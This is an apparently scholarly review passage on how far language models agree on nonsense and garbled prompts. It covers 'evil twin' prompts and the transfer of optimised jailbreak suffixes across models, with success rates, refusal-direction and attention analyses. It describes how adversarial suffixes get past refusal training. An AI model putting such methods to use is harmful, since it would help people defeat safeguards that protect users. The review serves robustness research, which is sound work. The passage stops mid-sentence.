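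Spiro's three forecasting models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 without the questions that had probably leaked. But each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so different models' errors on the same question include the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two models make forecasts unrelated to each other or to the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of the forecasts is 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.29 = 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore can't show that the models forecast alike. It would be more informative to correlate their forecasts separately for the events that happened and for those that didn't.

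All of these studies used ordinary questions that are hard to answer. A difficult physics question is still clear English in a familiar format, and thousands of similar questions are on the web. The studies show that models often make the same mistakes on such questions, but none of the studies measured agreement on out-of-support prompts or even on gibberish.

There is some evidence that models agree less when the next token is rare, even in ordinary text. Fehlauer and colleagues compared training runs and found that their predictions ended up fairly close together where the next token was common. Where it was rare, the predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. But the prompts were normal passages from the Pile, so this result is about rare continuations rather than unusual prompts.

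### Direct tests on made-up and nonsensical prompts

Few studies compare models' replies to random strings, invented languages or prompts that break a synthetic grammar. Most of those that do, including the experiments on a's and b's, report each model's results separately. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on tasks in invented languages, with random strings as controls. Scores ranged from 0.39 for Llama 3 70B to 0.92 for a Qwen model. These scores show large differences in ability, but not whether the models made the same mistakes.

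Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, gave several models random characters and nonsense syllables, among other prompts. For each next-token distribution, he calculated how far it was from uniform:

ED = 1 − entropy / log(vocabulary size)

Entropic deviation (ED) is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one token. On prompts with little or no meaning, three transformers from different developers had almost the same average ED, between 0.295 and 0.300. Mamba2, which has a different architecture, averaged 0.62.

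Two models can have equal ED and still make different predictions. If one is certain of "tea" and the other is certain of "coffee", both have an ED of 1, and the distance between their predictions is also 1. Each average also covers a reply of about 500 tokens, so after the first few tokens the model was mostly continuing its own text rather than the nonsense prompt.

The transformer figures are also hard to believe. On meaningful prompts their ED was about 0.34, which for Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens implies an average entropy of 7.8 nats per token. Good models have a loss of around 2 nats on ordinary text, and their entropy should be similar, so something may have gone wrong in the measurement.

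Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Shared Imagination*. They asked one model to write a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept in a subject such as physics or law, and to mark one of the four options as correct. A second model then answered the question with the options reordered. Thirteen models took both roles and wrote 8,840 questions in total.

The models matched the marked answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The rate rose to 86% when the question-writer first wrote a paragraph about the imaginary concept, even though the answering model never saw that paragraph. With 25% as the chance level, these rates give kappas of 0.39 and 0.81. If two models each match the marked answer on 86% of the same questions, they must agree with each other on at least 72% of them.

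Some of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. Most question-writers marked the longest option as the answer in over half the questions that followed a paragraph. Scoring each option separately with Mistral 7B and choosing the most predictable one matched the marked answer on 56% of those questions. With 56% as the baseline, the kappa for the 86% result falls to 0.68. That is still high, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried to guess the answers.

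The models may have learned similar patterns for what the right answer to a test question looks like. GPT-NeoX 20B, a large model from before ChatGPT, couldn't do the task, but the newer and much smaller Mistral 7B could, even without chat training. So low loss on general text doesn't seem to fully explain the result, and something in the newer models' training probably matters.

The concepts in this experiment were imaginary, but the questions were fluent and looked like ordinary multiple-choice questions. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The match rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the questions written without a paragraph.

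A direct test on random strings would not be difficult. The Pythia collection includes ten training runs for each of several small sizes, all with the same tokeniser and a public training corpus. Researchers could search that corpus to confirm that their strings were unusual, then measure the total variation distance between runs on each string. The distance between predictions for different strings would be the baseline for comparison. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of these runs at each size, but only on ordinary text and grammar tests.

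## Garbled prompts that several models read the same way

An automated search can find strings that look like nonsense to a person but get a sensible, predictable reply from a language model. If a string found on one model gets the same reply from others, those models agree on how to read a prompt that practically never appears in ordinary text. When the string stands for a harmless request, such as one for gardening advice, there is no reason for any model to refuse it. The test is then better evidence of how models read strange text than a test with suffixes that defeat refusals, where each model's safety training also affects the result.

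### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had a model write 100 replies to an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different string that made those replies as probable as possible. They call the result an evil twin because it is unreadable but has much the same effect on the model as the original prompt.

They measure how close the two prompts are by the KL divergence between the replies they lead to:

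KL(p*‖p) = average of [log P(d|p*) − log P(d|p)] over replies d to the original prompt

Here p* is the original prompt, p is the twin, and P(d|p) is the probability the model assigns to the whole reply d after prompt p. This compares two prompts in one model, unlike the agreement bound, which applies to a pair of models given the same prompt.

One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." The search, run on the chat model Vicuna 7B, found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which has a divergence of 3.7 nats from the original. Melamed and colleagues also showed the replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is readable but has a divergence of 19.4 nats, perhaps because it doesn't ask for exactly two ways.

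With a divergence of 3.7 nats, a typical reply to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable after the twin, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the divergence reaches 2 nats. Over a reply of 100 tokens, though, 3.7 nats averages 0.037 nats per token, which is a close match. Other searches did much worse. For the prompt "I started eating healthier.", the best of four versions of the search left a divergence of 17.7 nats.

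The search produced a prompt closer to the original than GPT-4's readable suggestion for 92% of the 100 prompts when it started from that suggestion, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

### Transfer from Vicuna to other chat models

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna to a range of other models. GPT-4 then rated each reply from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original prompt.

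| Model answering the twins | Top rating | Bottom rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna 7B (source) | 71 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 64 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

These are high rates for strings that most people couldn't read, and the models come from several developers. But Gemini Pro got more top ratings than both Vicuna, the model the search had tailored the strings to, and Llama 2 7B, the model Vicuna was built from. If the strings worked through some quirk of Vicuna's, Llama 2 7B should have responded better than Gemini Pro. The ratings look more like a measure of how well a model can work out what a corrupted message was meant to ask.

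A top rating is also a coarse measure of agreement, because two models can both receive one for explaining how to aerate soil even if they give different methods.

GPT-4 and both Claude models gave far more bottom-rated replies than the open models did. Their chat training may have made them more willing to say that a message made no sense, rather than less able to read it, but the ratings alone can't show which.

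The models in the table date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. Current models are probably better at deciphering corrupted text, but they may be more likely to ask the user what it means, so these rates don't show what a 2026 model would do.

### Transfer between larger and smaller models

A second experiment by Melamed and colleagues avoids chat training altogether. It uses seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. For each size, the search started from arbitrary tokens and looked for twins of 100 ordinary sentences. Melamed and colleagues then measured how well each twin worked on the other sizes. The average divergences for three of the models were:

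| Twins found on | Tested on 70M | Tested on 410M | Tested on 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.3 nats | 22.9 | 28.5 |
| 410M | 16.7 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| 6.9B | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.7 |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that twins transfer well from larger models to smaller ones and worse in the other direction. They compare a twin's divergence on the new model with its divergence on the model where they found it. Twins from the smallest model diverge more than twice as much on the largest (28.5 against 13.3), while twins from the largest diverge slightly less on the smallest (18.0 against 19.7).

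Much of this asymmetry arises because the larger models are harder to match with any garbled prompt, including their own. The 6.9B model's own twins have a divergence of 19.7 nats, against 13.3 for the 70M model's. It is fairer to compare borrowed twins with those found directly on the target model. On the 6.9B model, twins from the 70M model are 44% worse than its own. On the 70M model, twins from the 6.9B model are 35% worse than its own, so the difference between the two directions is small. Between the 410M and 6.9B models the difference reverses, with twins 14% worse when moved to the larger model and 29% worse when moved to the smaller one.

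In every column, the target model's own twins work best, so models respond somewhat differently to the same prompt even when they share data, data order and architecture. It is harder to judge how much of a twin's effect transfers to another model without a baseline, such as the divergence for an unrelated prompt.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

How much two models seem to agree on garbled prompts depends on how closely their outputs must match. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for short prompts that made the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce particular outputs. In a small transfer study, they took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with a two-token toxic comment and gave them to a version of GPT-3.

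GPT-3's completion began with the same token as GPT-2's on half of the prompts and was toxic on 20%. All of GPT-2's completions were toxic, so GPT-3 can have matched both tokens on at most about 20% of the prompts. It therefore matched the first token at least two and a half times as often as it matched both.

For one longer prompt, GPT-2 wrote "child murderer" and GPT-3 wrote "baby killer", which share no words but make the same accusation.

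Some agreement on the first token needs no special explanation, because the search didn't always return nonsense. One of its shorter results was the phrase "imposed the", completed with "death penalty", a completion to which any good model of English would give a high probability. The 50% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the two models start with the same token after three tokens chosen at random.

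### What happens inside a model

Two studies suggest that a model often turns a twin and an ordinary prompt into dissimilar internal features, even when it gives both the same reply.

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested two small models from Meta's OPT family on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared prompts written by people with five-token prompts found by search. The larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, answered correctly 46% of the time with the machine-made prompts and 29% with the human ones. The human prompts had an average perplexity of about 400. The machine-made prompts averaged about 30,000, not far below the 50,265 that a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give.

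Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which of the model's units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's type from the activity in any layer. Among human prompts, overlap in activity correlated with agreement in the answers at 0.60 in the larger model. Between human and machine-made prompts, that correlation was 0.13.

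The human prompts for each fact were near-paraphrases of one another, which may explain part of the difference in overlap. Kervadec and colleagues also report that units typical of machine-made prompts tend to respond to code fragments and odd symbols. This finding is based on the four units in each model that remained after strict filtering, and in the larger model those units also responded to many ordinary words. The overlap between the two types of prompt tended to be higher in the larger model, so the difference between them may be smaller in models of today's size.

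In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found a similar separation in chat models. They searched for 20-token strings that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna write particular sentences, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. They then compared Llama 2 7B's final internal state after successful gibberish, natural prompts and strings of random tokens. The successful gibberish formed its own cluster. It was as unpredictable to the model as the random strings, but its tokens followed one another in a slightly more orderly way. The clusters come from a two-dimensional map of a space with thousands of dimensions, so the distances between them mean little.

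Both studies examined the internals of one model at a time. They show that a garbled prompt can produce the same output as an ordinary prompt through different internal computations, but not whether a second model would process the garbled prompt the same way. Therefore, if two models represent ordinary text similarly, that is only weak evidence that they represent garbled text similarly.

### The familiar-fragments objection

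A twin that looks like nonsense may still contain most of the original question. The soil example keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two". If models respond only to these pieces, their agreement shows only that they have learned the same words.

The search finds such pieces even when it doesn't start with them. For the question of when atomic weapons were first used, a search that started from arbitrary tokens produced a string containing the Spanish for "when", the word "nuclear" and the beginning of the Russian for "used". The best machine-made prompt that Kervadec and colleagues quote for finding a place's continent contains the word "Antarctica".

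The objection applies especially to the 100 twins from Vicuna, because each search started from a readable suggestion by GPT-4. In the published list of Vicuna prompts, the search left one suggestion unchanged, a plain English question about the meaning of a phrase. Another twin contains the full phrase "difference between active and regular listening". It is unsurprising when Gemini or GPT-4 answers these prompts.

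Melamed and colleagues tested whether a twin's effect comes entirely from a few keywords. They replaced tokens one at a time with a placeholder for unknown text and measured how much the model's replies changed. If most of a twin were filler, most replacements should have had little effect. But replacing a token generally changed the replies more for twins than for ordinary prompts.

Rakotonirina, whose co-authors include Kervadec, came to a more mixed conclusion with a finer test. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used ten-token prompts that made a model produce an exact continuation, and tried deleting tokens as well as replacing them. Most of their detailed results come from 208 prompts for Pythia 6.9B. They could shorten 73% of these without changing the continuation at all, and those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The remaining tokens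 fell into three rough groups:

- The last token mattered most. It could almost never go, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation.
- Keywords had only a few possible substitutes, usually close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
- Fillers had to be there, but dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens could take their place.

Fillers help explain why Melamed and colleagues got a different result. A token can be necessary without carrying a specific meaning, and a single unusual placeholder may be a bad substitute for it even when many common tokens would have worked.

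In both of the other studies, most tokens in a prompt mattered, but a minority could be deleted without breaking it. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing one randomly chosen token broke more than 70% of successful gibberish prompts. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' data, about 19% of all tokens could be removed, so deleting one at random should break roughly 80% of prompts, which is consistent with Cherepanova and Zou's result.

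Word order matters too. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the continuation almost always changed beyond recognition, even if the last token stayed in place, so the prompts don't work merely as sets of keywords. But individual words do seem to contribute their own meanings. In one garbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Few cases were this clear, and the tendency across all single-word changes was modest.

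The keywords in a garbled prompt need not appear in the reply. Cherepanova and Zou found that their 20-token strings shared only about two tokens with the target sentence, and that the number shared was not significantly related to success. Strings aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", though the sentences never did. The model had presumably learned from web pages what kind of text tends to appear near that word.

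These deletion and replacement tests each concern a single model, so they show what a prompt's effect depends on but not what makes it transfer. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention an earlier study which found, as the objection predicts, that the machine-made prompts that worked best across models contained a larger share of English words and depended less on word order than those that didn't transfer. Jones and colleagues' results also fit the objection. Prompts found on GPT-J scored as more natural under GPT-3 than prompts found on the smaller GPT-2, even though the search didn't favour natural text.

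### Whether the prompts are out of support

Rakotonirina and colleagues searched Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, for every pair of adjacent tokens in their prompts. Most pairs never occurred there, but pairs made up of a prompt's last token and the first token of its continuation were about as common as pairs in natural text.

These prompts are therefore in the far tail of the training distribution, or outside its support, even though many of their parts are familiar. The agreement bound applies to whole prefixes, so familiar parts aren't enough for it to cover these prompts. Several models still answer them sensibly, and this agreement goes beyond what low loss guarantees.

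This needs a different explanation, most likely that models learn to use words in whatever context they appear. Rakotonirina and colleagues found some support for this with ordinary prompts. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens in English passages without changing what the model wrote next, and what remained often read like a telegram. A model that needs so little of a normal sentence should also be able to use a few relevant words in a garbled one. Web text gives models plenty of practice at this, since it includes search queries, lists of tags, spelling mistakes and pages that mix languages.

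Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search on three untrained copies of the larger OPT model, and nearly all the resulting prompts scored 0%, so architecture alone can't produce the effect. They suggest that models can use unnatural prompts because of the transformer architecture combined with web data that many models partly share.

This kind of agreement may not extend to strings with no relevant words. When Cherepanova and Zou gave chat models random tokens, the models typically replied that the question made no sense. Giving the same reply is a kind of agreement, but it probably happens because developers train models to respond that way to anything unintelligible.

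To test whether the recognisable words alone explain the transfer, researchers could keep those words in place in each twin, replace the other tokens with random ones, and give both versions to models other than the source. If the altered twins got as many good answers as the originals, the familiar words would explain the transfer. If they got far fewer, the models would also have to be responding similarly to the apparently meaningless tokens, which would be much stronger evidence of agreement outside the training distribution.

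## How often optimised suffixes transfer between models

A model only has to understand a garbled question about gardening to answer it, but whether an adversarial suffix works also depends on the model's safety training.

Researchers use "transfer" for two results. A suffix found with one request may work with other requests on the same model, which many papers call universality, or it may work on a different model. Only transfer across models is direct evidence about whether two models agree. Many experiments test both at once by trying a suffix on a new model with new requests, so a failure could come from either change.

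### Success rates on the chatbots of 2023

The best-known results come from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their search repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the changes that make the source models more likely to begin a reply by agreeing to the request. In a test of transfer across requests only, they optimised a suffix on a single model with 25 requests and tried it on 100 new requests to the same model. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna 7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B chat.

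To test transfer between models, "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimised three suffixes. Two came from separate runs on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained partly on ChatGPT's replies. The third came from a run that also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. The paper then tested the three suffixes on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests.

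They report success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The PaLM-2 and Claude 2 figures count a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined together. The paper's table of results gives pooled rates for the two OpenAI models that are slightly lower than the ones in its text. It also gives the rates for single suffixes:

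| Target | Any of the four | Three joined together | Best of the three alone | Plain instruction to agree | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6% | 79.6% | 47.4% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 | 46.9% | 24.2% | 34.5% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.9% | 38.4% | 37.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PaLM-2 | 66.0% | 14.4% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |

The best short suffix on each model did much worse than the pooled attack, but it still beat both baselines by a wide margin on every model except Claude 2. This shows some transfer to commercial models.

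PaLM-2 was scored more generously than the other models, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from it for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The pooled figure therefore allowed up to 32 replies per request. With the best short suffix, the average chance that a single reply complied could be anywhere from 5.4%, if that chance was the same for every request, to 36.1%, if each request either always got a compliant reply or never did.

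The suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests. On GPT-4, three of the four had success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes had been independent, those three alone would have covered 65% of the requests, but all four together covered only 46.9%. Some requests were probably easier to get past GPT-4, whichever suffix followed them.

The choice of source models had large and uneven effects. The suffix found with Guanaco as an additional source worked 37.6% of the time on Claude Instant 1, compared with 2.6% for the better of the two suffixes found with Vicuna alone. On GPT-4, the Guanaco suffix did slightly worse than the better Vicuna one. Only two runs used Vicuna alone and only one added Guanaco, so chance may explain part of these differences.

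Longer searches could also reduce transfer. In the run with four source models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the suffix kept improving on the source models. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Presumably the search first exploited something the models had in common, then features specific to the source models.

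Two of the low rates may have causes other than the model's own response to harmful requests. Claude's chat interface appeared to screen prompts before they reached the model, which may have lowered its score. The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than a short one because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer input and replied with a request for clarification. A high rate can also be weak evidence of a suffix's effect. On Pythia 12B, the suffixes succeeded almost every time, but so did the plain instruction to agree.

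### Readable parts of a suffix

Some of the transfer may come from ordinary language, as with the garbled prompts in the previous section. One suffix contained a legible English instruction close to the goal of the search. Zou and colleagues also noticed that suffixes found on several requests and models at once tended to have more recognisable structure, though they call this anecdotal.

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, give an example without any refusals to overcome. A four-word string that earlier researchers had used to make GPT-2 produce racist text also worked on OPT-350M, a model from a different developer. Only the last word, the name of a racial group, had a clear meaning. When the researchers shuffled the words, 6 of the 24 possible orders led to coherent racist text, and in five of those six the group's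 name came last. When they replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, only five led to problematic text. The name had no such effect by itself, so the other words also contributed. The analysis covers only one string, so it can't show how common this pattern is.

### A stricter test on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the suffix search with three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They found three suffixes for each set and tried them on 13 open models. They used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, to judge the replies. They then measured the increase over the success rate with no suffix, averaging the results for the three suffixes instead of counting a success if any of them worked.

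The mean increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B chat and Starling 7B beta. Meade and colleagues count a decrease as zero, so none of the suffixes raised the rate on these models. They tested the suffixes with the same 25 requests they had used in the search, so the failure must come from the change of model rather than from new requests.

A suffix with a true success rate of 11% would fail on all 25 requests by chance in about one test in 20. Nine suffixes are much less likely to all fail this way on three different models.

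Some of the other models were more vulnerable. Suffixes from two of the three source sets transferred to MPT 7B chat to some extent, and those found on Vicuna alone transferred to Guanaco 7B.

Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes directly on Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models. These did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat. This is weak evidence that the two versions respond differently, because many of the suffixes hardly worked on the model they were optimised on, and a suffix that fails on both models doesn't show a difference between them. The three suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points, and two of them produced no harmful replies.

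Suffixes found on Vicuna did not work on Llama 2 7B, which is more informative because both models are vulnerable to some suffixes. Searches succeed easily on Vicuna, and Zou and colleagues found a suffix for Llama 2 7B that worked with 84% of new requests. The comparison is uncertain, mainly because the two studies judged success differently and Meade and colleagues' own searches on Llama 2 gave lower and more variable rates.

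### Why the two studies are compatible

Meade and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that most runs of the search fail to produce a suffix that works on most other models, but they do not rule out that some suffixes transfer to preference-trained models. Zou and colleagues had shown that a few suffixes together could break particular models much of the time.

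Part of the difference comes from the method of counting, since the same replies can produce different figures. Suppose three suffixes succeed on 0%, 0% and 60% of requests. The success rate for "any of the three" is 60%, but the average is 20%. If the target already answers 10% of the requests without a suffix, the average increase is about 17 points, with decreases counted as zero.

The measured transfer rate also depends on how success is judged. According to Meade and colleagues, the earlier study's automatic check searched replies for stock refusal phrases. A confused or off-topic reply without one of these phrases could therefore count as a success, and such replies are more likely after a string of nonsense than after an ordinary request.

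The choice of target models probably matters most. Many of the open models in the 2023 study had learned to refuse by imitating example replies. Meade and colleagues added several that had also been trained on comparisons between better and worse replies (preference training), and these resisted the suffixes most consistently.

### Preference training and imitation

Meade and colleagues made the clearest comparison between the two kinds of training, using one pretrained model. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training, to imitate replies from Llama 2 7B chat. The imitation copied the original's refusals well, giving harmful replies 0.2% of the time across five sets of harmful requests without suffixes, while the original gave none. But the search for suffixes succeeded on the imitation within a few steps, while the original resisted for much longer.

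The two models started from the same pretrained model and refused almost exactly the same ordinary requests, but they responded differently to suffixes. The pretraining loss can't explain this difference, and a safety test using only plain requests couldn't have revealed it.

Preference training may make refusals more robust because it penalises bad replies as well as rewarding good ones, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Meta may have used far more safety examples than the imitation was trained on, and the amount of safety data could matter more than the method. OpenChat 3.5 is also an exception, because it resisted transferred suffixes without preference training. GPT-3.5 is another, because it had preference training but was the commercial model on which the suffixes worked most often.

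Transfer rates may also overstate how similar models trained by imitation are to the source. If a model's refusals are fragile, many strange strings may break them, including ones found on a very different model. Subtracting the rate without a suffix doesn't correct for this, so researchers would also need the random-string baseline described earlier.

Suffixes optimised on these models transferred to new requests much more easily than to other models. For all four models trained by imitation that Meade and colleagues examined closely, suffixes raised the success rate more on 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search. The suffixes also worked on requests for hate speech and requests about controversial topics, neither of which the search had included. A suffix can therefore work with a wide range of requests on one model and still fail on another.

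### The refusal direction

Several studies have looked inside models to find out why suffixes work. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built on a discovery by Arditi and colleagues about refusals. A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a prompt, differ on average between harmful and harmless requests:

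refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Both averages use activations from the last prompt token in one chosen layer. Adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves the activations away from refusal. If r is the refusal direction, the suffix's push is

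push = (activation without the suffix)·r − (activation with the suffix)·r

For example, if adding the suffix lowers the dot product with r from 8 to 3, the push is 5. The researchers also measured how far the activations moved in all other directions, and how strongly the request pointed towards refusal without the suffix.

The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix with the 99 requests it was not designed for. With the other measures held at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and about 37 on Llama 2 7B chat. The size of the push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own position mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained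 less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

This relation is partly expected, because the refusal direction separates prompts that models tend to refuse from prompts they tend to answer. A suffix that gets a harmful request answered should therefore usually move the activations away from refusal. A large push may then be a sign that an attack succeeded rather than the cause of its success.

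To test whether the push has a causal effect, Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. The success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% when the preference was too strong. This supports a modest causal role. The 1.4% rate is also a useful comparison for transfer between models, because it means that suffixes found on Llama 3.2 rarely worked with a different request even on Llama 3.2 itself.

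Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 1B worked on Qwen 2.5 3B more often than the reverse. They describe this as better transfer from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker safety training. But of the four models, Qwen was the easiest to break with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 was the hardest. The difference may mostly reflect how easily each target breaks, as it did with the Pythia models, where the larger ones were harder to match with any garbled prompt.

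Agreement between two models on a fixed set of prompts, as measured by kappa, is the same in both directions even when the transfer rates differ. In the earlier example with 100 strange prompts, the transfer rate is 67% from A to B but 50% from B to A. A difference in transfer rates therefore does not establish how much the models agree.

Suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen again succeeded more often when the push was larger, with the odds of success rising about fourfold per standard deviation. Too few suffixes succeeded from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to detect a pattern.

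These results help explain why a suffix works on one model, but not why the same suffix would also work on another. Each model has its own refusal direction in its own internal coordinates. To transfer, a suffix has to move both models' activations away from their respective refusal directions, and the definition of the push doesn't make that likely.

### Attention to the suffix

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied why some suffixes work with many requests. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them with 741 requests. Most worked with more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest with 20% to 60%. In a smaller comparison, suffixes optimised for one request worked on average with 11% of requests on Gemma, 35% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 2% on Llama 3.1 8B.

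Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix, the attacks consistently failed. Copying the attention outputs at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one was enough to make most of the failed attacks succeed.

They then calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention result at the last formatting token, with the contributions of all tokens adding up to 1. Suffixes found by search contributed at least 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful request contributed much less than usual. If the request has little influence at that point, the activations should contain less evidence that it is harmful. This may be why successful suffixes move a model away from its refusal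 direction.

Suffixes with a stronger contribution tended to work with more requests. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 across 350 suffixes. The pattern also appeared among refused attempts alone, so it wasn't just a result of successful attacks producing different activations.

Weakening the strongest attention signals from the user's message to the formatting tokens reduced the success rate on a set of difficult attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by one percentage point or less. This is strong evidence that attention to the suffix helps the attacks succeed.

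All of these tests, however, concern transfer across requests, not between models. Three models from different developers were vulnerable in the same general way, but different strings may exploit that weakness in each. Ben-Tov and colleagues' measure could help to test this. Researchers could check whether suffixes found on Gemma that dominate attention there also dominate it in Qwen and Llama.

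### More recent measurements

The 2023 study's rates for commercial chatbots come from models that developers have since replaced. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Companies may also add filters without announcing them, as Meade and colleagues point out, so a test on a commercial chatbot measures the whole system, not just the model. So these rates are a poor guide to how often suffixes transfer to the leading models of 2026.

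*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer to five older open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It tested 2,000 attacks, 100 from each of 20 source models, and 36% succeeded on Mistral 7B. Success rates also depended strongly on the set of requests. On a separate benchmark, with attacks from five source models, 11.8% succeeded on Mistral 7B and 5.3% across all five targets.

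In the same study, suffixes designed for one request to Mistral 7B worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time. The rate varied little with the type of request or how far the search had progressed. Wertheizer and colleagues take this as evidence that suffixes exploit a common direction inside the model that leads it to comply.

Weak safety training could produce the same pattern. If Mistral's refusals are easy enough to break, a poorly optimised suffix may work as well as a well-optimised one, and the type of request may hardly matter. On Llama 3.2 1B, suffixes very rarely worked with a second request, which suggests that these suffixes don't always transfer well across requests. The studies used different requests and judges, though, so the size of the gap between the two models isn't reliable.

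Wertheizer and colleagues also argue that suffixes transfer across models because the models represent harmful requests in similar ways. Within three families of models, pairs with more similar representations had higher transfer rates, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For pairs from different families, the correlation was −0.34, and it was also negative on the three other similarity measures they tried. Related models share training data, architecture and often a tokeniser, any of which could increase both similarity and transfer. The negative correlations between families make it hard to argue that similarity alone causes transfer.

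The researchers tested their explanation by training models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. Transfer then fell to 1.1% or less on all five targets. But the training also had other objectives, including one that moved the model's activations on harmful requests towards its refusal direction. When they retrained Mistral without the objective that pushed the representations apart, transfer still fell to 0%, but refusals of harmless requests that sounded harmful rose by 32 percentage points. Making the representations less similar may have helped to avoid this side effect, but it wasn't necessary to stop the transfer.

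## Written jailbreaks and the similarity of models' representations

In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, suffixes transferred more often between models with similar representations only when the models came from the same family. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested this link on a larger scale and with many kinds of jailbreak. They conclude that jailbreaks transfer because models represent prompts in similar ways, not just because safety training is fragile.

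If they are right, researchers could predict how similarly two models behave on strange prompts from how the models process ordinary ones. The agreement bound gives no reason to expect this.

### The models and the prompts

The study covers 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Seven are Llama models from Meta, seven are Gemma models from Google and six are Qwen models from Alibaba. All date from 2024 and had safety training.

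The study's first preprint, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), describes applying 33 attacks to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million replies in total. A language model then gave each reply a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered the original request. A confused reply scored low even if it wasn't a refusal.

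The ten scores give two measures:

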